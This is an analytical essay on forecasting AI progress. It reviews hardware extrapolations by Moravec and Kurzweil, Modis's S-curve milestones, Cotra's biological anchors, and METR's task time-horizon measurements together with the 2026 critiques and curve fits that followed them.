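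The trend may have lasted partly because people believed in it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) cites an IBM research head who suspected that Moore's law was just a set of industry goals. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) writes that companies that wanted to grow tried to beat the usual pace, while those that couldn't match it lost business. A target that a whole industry plans around is easier to forecast than most trends, at least while the industry can afford to meet it, but nobody could plan machine intelligence in the same way.

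Moore's law also outlasted many expert warnings. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that the end was near. Progress then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres. Moravec rightly dismissed them, but he expected components based on quantum interference to replace ordinary silicon transistors. Manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors instead. Simple extrapolation predicted progress better than the engineers' arguments that it would stop or Moravec's guess about which technology would continue it.

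### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the retina because he knew how much computing a robot needed to do the same job.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
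3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

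The third step is the least certain. Moravec estimates that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would make the brain only 1,000 times as powerful as the retina.

Moravec gives 500 MIPS for the computers running AI programs in 1998, and reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, his estimate of the pace in the late 1990s, that would happen in 2015 or 2016. At 18 months per doubling it would happen in 2024, and at two years in 2033. Moravec expected the hardware in $1,000 machines in the 2020s, later than the late-1990s pace implies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

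Moravec had made such forecasts before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he describes how they changed.

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | about the same | a supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
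| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The early dates depended on government projects that never happened. Between the mid-1980s and 1998, he made the goal a hundred times harder by asking for ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

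Moravec also argued that AI had barely had a chance to progress because its programs had so little computing power. Many AI researchers disagreed, and thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, joked about needing two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When that power began to double every year after 1990, programs started to read print, recognise speech and drive across country.

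This is good evidence that slow computers had held AI back, but it doesn't show that fast ones would be enough. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a laboratory could speed up AI by firing most of its staff and giving supercomputers to the rest.

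### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil's forecast is more ambitious because the doubling time shrinks. In his data, computing power per $1,000 doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve until it runs out of potential and another replaces it. He counts five in computing so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

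A chain of S-curves can produce steady exponential growth. Suppose each technology replaces the last after 20 years and has a ceiling 1,000 times as high. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so computing power doubles every two years on average. For it to double faster, each new technology must arrive sooner or bring a larger improvement. With five technologies, there are only four replacements to learn from, and a sixth technology may not be ready when the fifth levels off.

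In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explains the acceleration with two feedbacks. Better computers help engineers learn how to build still better ones, and the money spent on computing also grows exponentially. With V for computing power per dollar, W for knowledge and N for resources,

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

If N were constant, W would grow exponentially. Because N grows, the growth rate of W also rises. His fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

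S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling times in the table follow from this formula.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years | |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one human brain |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months | all human brains |

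His figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is a hundred times Moravec's. It is enough to simulate the function of each brain region. Simulating every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹, which the formula gives for 2031 or 2032. Kendiukhov reports other estimates ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, a gap that would take 57 years to cross at 18 months per doubling.

Kurzweil has argued that such disagreements hardly matter, because even a thousandfold error would delay human-level AI by only about nine years. That is true if computing power doubles at least once a year.

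### Modis's single S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis, who has long worked with S-curves, thinks that change as a whole follows one and is now at its fastest. His evidence is a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, combined from thirteen sources. Kurzweil used the data behind the same list to argue that history is accelerating towards a singularity.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, assumes that all the milestones are equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Each milestone therefore adds

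ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is a constant and ΔT the number of years to the next milestone. Shorter gaps mean more complexity. He fits both a logistic curve and an exponential to the total, plotting it against the number of the milestone instead of the year. Both fit about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent point. On the logistic curve, the world reached the midpoint in about 1990.

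| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis argued that the exponential had failed because it predicted five milestones on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy by 2021, and none had arrived. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone. If he is right, the logistic forecast was ten years too late and the exponential fourteen years too early, so neither did much better than the other. A new fit to 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, puts the milestone after AI between 2050 and 2052.

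The slowdown in Modis's forecast comes from the fitted curve. On the dates in his earlier list, with AI added, the gaps between milestones are still shrinking, and the last four are 123, 50, 45 and 28 years. He forecasts that the next gap will be about as long as the last, at 27 to 29 years, and that the one after that will be 35 to 40 years. The midpoint of his curve has also moved later, from the internet milestone to a point between the internet and AI. Sandberg and colleagues' fits to unfinished growth drifted in the same way.

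The choice of milestones is a problem for both men. People remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make recent milestones seem closer together. Modis raises this possibility himself, and says he was told that Facebook belonged on the list. He replies that people are unlikely to have forgotten the greatest events of the last few centuries. But choosing milestones also requires judgment, such as whether the smartphone counts, and adding one recent milestone changes the forecast.

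Modis's objection to Kurzweil's chain of S-curves is easier to test. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he accepts that one S-curve can follow another but says that slow periods separate them. If he is right, growth in computing power per dollar should slow between technologies, even if it later recovers.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia released in October 2022 for $1,599, can do up to about 83 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or 52 trillion per $1,000. With the less precise 8-bit numbers that many AI models can use, it can do about 410 trillion per $1,000. Moravec's target was 100 trillion, so the card reached about half the target with 32-bit numbers and about four times the target with 8-bit numbers. A graphics card isn't a complete computer and rarely runs at its peak speed, but his forecast of the 2020s was about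 right.

Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ calculations for $1,000 in about 2023, but the card falls short of that by a factor of about 190 with 32-bit numbers and 24 with 8-bit ones. Computing power per dollar still grew exponentially, doubling about every 19 months between the formula's figure for 2000 and the card's 32-bit figure. But the predicted acceleration didn't happen, and part of the growth came from replacing general-purpose processors with graphics processors. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) that, for graphics processors alone, computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

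At that rate it would take 11 to 19 years to close the gap. A thousandfold error would add 25 years at the actual pace, not the nine Kurzweil claimed. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he also predicted another billionfold gain in computing per dollar within 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months, whereas doubling every two and a half years would produce about a thousandfold gain.

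Forecasts of when computers would match the brain are harder to judge, because nobody has established how much computing a brain does. A home computer can now roughly match a brain by Moravec's estimate but not yet by Kurzweil's, and even the largest supercomputers fall far short of the highest estimates. Moravec's success therefore shows that he extrapolated hardware well, but it doesn't show that his estimate for the brain was correct.

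Kurzweil separates his hardware forecast from his software forecast. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that many observers accept the first, but that whether the software will exist is more controversial. According to Computerwoche, he predicted that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025. Nobody has done that in enough detail to reproduce what a brain does. He also expected AI to pass as human by 2029, and has a $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Many neuroscientists and AI researchers called that forecast highly unrealistic at the time. It looks much more reasonable now that computer programs can converse, translate and write code well, although they learned to do so from huge collections of text and not from a copy of the brain.

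### The gradings of Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale. The table gives the results from his nine assessors, from a separate group of volunteers, and from a later assessment in which 34 people graded 105 statements about 2019. The 2019 percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

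| Predictions for | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | separate group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil scored his 2009 predictions much higher, counting 127 of 147 as correct in one assessment and 102 of 108 in another. Part of the difference comes from vague wording and from how he divided the text into predictions. The volunteers may also have been too strict or unaware of some existing products. Even so, no reasonable adjustment would raise their 42% to his 86% or more.

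The percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that most local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for saying that most local roads would stay the same. The predictions also aren't independent. All 34 assessors agreed on only five of the 2019 predictions, which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote meetings, so one wrong idea about how people would communicate produced several failures.

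The worse score for 2019 could mean that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but expected it too early. Speech recognition and translation became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2019. Regrading the same predictions in 2029 and 2039 would test this. However, a forecaster who sets no deadline can always claim to be early. The score should also rise with time anyway, because many of the predictions were that a technology would exist, and these remain true once it has been invented.

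His record isn't unusual. The programmer Dan Luu examined the predictions of the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list and found that every futurist whose predictions were old enough to check had a poor record.

### Why computing forecasts did better than others

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

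In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the whole list passed. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, so they were far too confident. The highest-rated forecasts included business use of computers, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

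Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Cheaper components make new uses affordable, and those uses attract more people and money, which keep the trend going. This is plausible, but the 80% rests on few cases, since a hundred forecasts in nine fields average only about eleven per field. Some forecasts were also easy to satisfy. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify how many businesses or what they would use computers for.

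Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Of the nine characteristics they tested, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. A forecaster who dates human-level AI by extrapolating computing power uses a quantitative method for both questions, although the trend only helps to predict when.

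Even a correct hardware trend can lead to wrong predictions about products. Suppose enough computing power is certain to arrive on time, but a product also needs good software, a comfortable display and willing buyers. If each has an independent 70% chance of being ready by the due date, the product has only a 34% chance. The virtual reality Kurzweil predicted needed all of these and more. Sometimes a product is feasible but people don't want it, and *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives automated department stores as an example.

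Forecasters can also misjudge who will pay for computing power. Moravec thought AI would have to wait for cheap computers, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person could. But in the same article he noted that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they learn, so a large computer could train a program once for use on many small ones. AI companies now do this, spending far more than $20 million to train a model that millions of people use. The price of a computer as powerful as the brain therefore matters less than the cost of training.

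### From Cotra's model to current forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that cost. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so if a machine learned as efficiently as a child, training it would take about 10²⁴ calculations. Repeating all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She put most of her probability between these two figures, on estimates of how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need.

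She combined these estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Developers had passed 10²⁴ calculations by then without transforming the economy, so the lowest estimate was too low for the kind of AI she meant. The revision shows that the forecast depends heavily on how the goal is defined, which data on computing power can't determine.

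Experts have never agreed on when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of AI in *How We're Predicting AI* and found that the experts contradicted one another. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a large panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-range questions. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

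In July 2026, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users are mostly not specialists. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Metaculus lists a fixed set of tests.

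## S-curves fitted to AI capability in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who extrapolate computing power have to estimate how much of it human-level ability requires. They can avoid this step by extrapolating measurements of what AI models can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted S-curves to METR's data and argued that growth could soon level off.

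### How METR estimates a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are too few usable times.
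2. An AI model attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms.

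Let t be the length of a task, h the model's time horizon and β a constant for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve in the third step gives the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. This is an S-curve in task length, so it doesn't imply that progress over time will level off.

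The line in the fourth step is

ln h = a + b · d

where d is the release date. A straight line in logarithms is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln(2)/b. METR's first estimate was about seven months, and the line accounted for 98% of the variation. From a horizon of one hour in early 2025, it takes 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, or a little over four years at that rate.

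A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at many two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also differ from most work in having clear instructions and automatic scoring.

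In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old results for the earliest models) |
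| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Changing the tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although METR was measuring mostly the same AI models. The choice of starting year affects the estimate even more. A forecaster in early 2026 could cite METR for a doubling time of anywhere between three and seven months.

METR compared its exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and both fitted the horizons much worse. It rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings.

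### A midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR dismissed the S-curve too quickly. METR had reported that the midpoint of such a curve would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

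The S-curve was chosen to minimise squared error in minutes, and its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the time horizon, so comparing the two curves' errors in minutes favours the S-curve.

Minimising squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. A 20% error is 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, but only about one minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts about a thousand times as much as the second. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add only 29 to the total squared error, which is about 411 for the published S-curve, although the same error would be infinite if measured in logarithms.

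The S-curve is therefore mostly a fit to a few models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April, Grok 4 had 109 in July, GPT-5 had 138 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 173 in November. The horizon rose by roughly 11 minutes a month. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the fit placed the midpoint in that period.

Logarithms suit these data better, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's 95% intervals ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, about a factor of two in each direction for both. A fit in minutes treats both horizons as if METR had measured them to within the same number of minutes.

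The midpoint also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling there. The midpoint, 6 June, falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, which have horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes, and its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. The published error gives a firmer limit. The squared errors total 411, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes, and it was at 129 minutes or less when Grok 4 came out. By then it had passed half its ceiling, so the ceiling can't be above about 260 minutes.

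METR had already published two higher results. In December 2025 it estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, but the interval (110 to 1,268 minutes) was too wide to rule out the S-curve. On 4 February 2026, five days before the date on the preprint, it published a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2 on the new tasks. Neither model is among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used.

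### Separate curves for base and reasoning abilities

The paper's second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for a slowdown. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem in text before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the underlying model:

h = c · B(d) · (1 + g · R(d))

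B is the base ability and R is the reasoning ability. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and R is zero for models without reasoning. The constant c sets the overall scale, and g sets the strength of reasoning. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If two factors each grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the product grows at 100%, then at 50% once one factor has levelled off, and stops growing once both have. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. On this view, METR's exponential amounts to a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies rests on the same assumption. Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect another breakthrough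 on the scale of reasoning, which they say the data can't settle.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves, in place of the two S-curves. The mean squared errors were 204 for S-curves, 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponentials, and they took this as a sign that S-curves were more plausible. But METR's own curve, a limiting case of the exponential version with g close to zero, had an error of only 340. The exponential version's large error therefore comes from the fitting method, which maximised the likelihood of the task results instead of minimising error in minutes, and not from the exponential shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors between differently fitted models isn't fair.

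The midpoint of the reasoning curve also falls more than six months after the last data point, and only about half a dozen of the models could reason. Its estimated date depends mainly on the assumption that reasoning follows an S-curve.

The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues don't state its ceiling, but a rough estimate is about 12 hours at most. A time horizon that doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would reach almost six hours in June 2026. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then and reasoning was at half its ceiling, the horizon could at most double again.

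### What METR measured next

METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table compares these results with the single S-curve and with several exponentials. Each exponential starts from the horizon of a model released in November 2025 and is extended to early February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and to the end of March, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

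| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | at most about 3.3 hours | at most about 3.3 hours |
| 196-day doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, old tasks | 3.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 196-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 6.9 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 131-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 7.8 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 89-day doubling from Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 9.4 hours | 14.3 hours |
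| METR's result | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

The exponential forecasts were also too low. METR's headline doubling time of seven months did only slightly better than the S-curve when both started from the same final model. The closest forecast used the 89-day doubling time, which METR had published before it measured either model. But METR had published slower rates alongside it, so a forecaster would have needed a reason to prefer the trend since 2024 over the longer one.

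The new results are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit. For Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

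The change of tasks also makes the comparison with the S-curve inexact. Among recent models measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase in measured horizon on the new tasks, at 55%. If Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval and had gained as much from the new tasks, its horizon on the old ones would be about 3.2 hours, just under the estimated ceiling. The same allowance for Mythos Preview gives about 5.5 hours, well above even the 260-minute limit. The single S-curve therefore failed even with this allowance, but the results are too imprecise to choose between doubling times of three and five months.

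The two-part model did better at first only because it followed METR's exponential, and it too forecast much less than METR measured. METR's measurement for Mythos Preview was already above the model's estimated ceiling of 12 hours, although the lower part of the measurement's interval was not. The more direct test of the model is whether growth levelled off after July 2026.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR had added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This growth is evidence against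 a plateau in mid-2026. It is still too early to rule out a slower levelling-off, since a logistic component has half its growth left at the midpoint.

Ge and colleagues aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were right that the data couldn't exclude an S-curve and that METR had given alternatives little space. But they also described their evidence as support for a plateau in the near future. They asked researchers to check the competing curves as new data arrived, and their own curves did worst on that check.

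### Does an unexplained trend last as long again?

The blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when somebody analyses it. His other examples are forecasts that solar installation would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise. He is somewhat unfair to the paper in presenting its curve as a prediction of the likely future. Like Sandberg and colleagues, he picked his examples because they failed.

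Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. When that isn't possible, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so he expects the trend to continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

The calculation assumes that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years, the probability that it ends within the next x years is

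x / (T + x)

With T = 7 and x = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The probability reaches 50% when x equals T, so the median is seven years. Alexander calls seven years the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because very long survival times are too likely for it to be finite.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it doesn't determine which starting date is right, as Alexander partly concedes when he calls 2019 arbitrary. He applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, and if that counts as a change of shape, the trend was about two years old in the spring of 2026. Under the rule, the chance of it ending within another two years is then 50%.

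The assumption that people examine a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. They notice a trend once it has become striking, and they may begin to question it because they have seen signs of strain.

The rule can badly mislead forecasters who ignore causes. In 1960 it would have given a 0.5% chance that von Foerster's two thousand years of accelerating population growth would end within ten years, but the acceleration ended almost at once. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but data on births and deaths would have been a better guide.

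The rule also doesn't specify what happens when a trend ends. Growth could slow, stop or speed up, and the last two changes in METR's estimates of the trend were both towards faster growth. Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a plateau simply because all exponentials end. It is much weaker as a forecast of AI in 2033, because Alexander recommends it only where forecasters know nothing about the causes, and they know a fair amount about the money, chips and data behind AI.

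### Whether every doubling is equally hard

A curve fitted to time horizons is only as meaningful as the unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that can only rise or stay flat:

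log-odds of success = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is the AI model's ability. They estimated a single curve f for all the models and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted success on held-out tasks better than the baseline on all twelve measures they used.

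Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, leading models crossed the flat region, so some of the growth in the time horizon over that period reflects the tasks more than the models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend as a whole. Their estimates of ability, which don't depend on the conversion to human time, rise almost exactly in line with the logarithm of METR's horizons.

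Their result makes extrapolation riskier. The available tasks stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond that. If difficulty barely rises between one-day and one-week tasks, a small improvement in the models could multiply the time horizon several times. If it rises steeply, the horizon could level off while the models keep improving at the same rate. Either change in the trend would come from the tasks, but a forecaster could easily mistake the plateau for an S-curve in AI capability.

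Human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst adjusted for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. The analyst could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could bias the slope.

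The length of the time horizon matters if the forecast concerns real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. On the first point, METR replies that the horizon at 80% success has grown at a similar rate, though from a lower level. It was about four hours for Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons more than 30 times as long.

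A constant 30-fold gap would only delay the trend by about five doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and covers only a few months. METR's November results are consistent with his finding, since models did worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. There is therefore good evidence of exponential growth on tasks that a program can mark, but the growth rate on less tidy work is still uncertain.

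### Why percentage scores form S-curves

Most AI benchmarks give a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%. A plot of such scores over time has to flatten even if the models improve at a constant rate. METR's formula shows this exactly. If the time horizon grows exponentially, so that h = h₀ · e^(rd), the success rate on tasks of a fixed length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h₀)^β · e^(−βrd))

This is a logistic curve in time, with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at the date when the horizon equals t. The table shows a horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months, with β = 1.

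| Month | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 33% | 11% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% | 20% |
| 12 | 2 hours | 67% | 33% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 20 | 8 hours | 89% | 67% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 94% | 80% |

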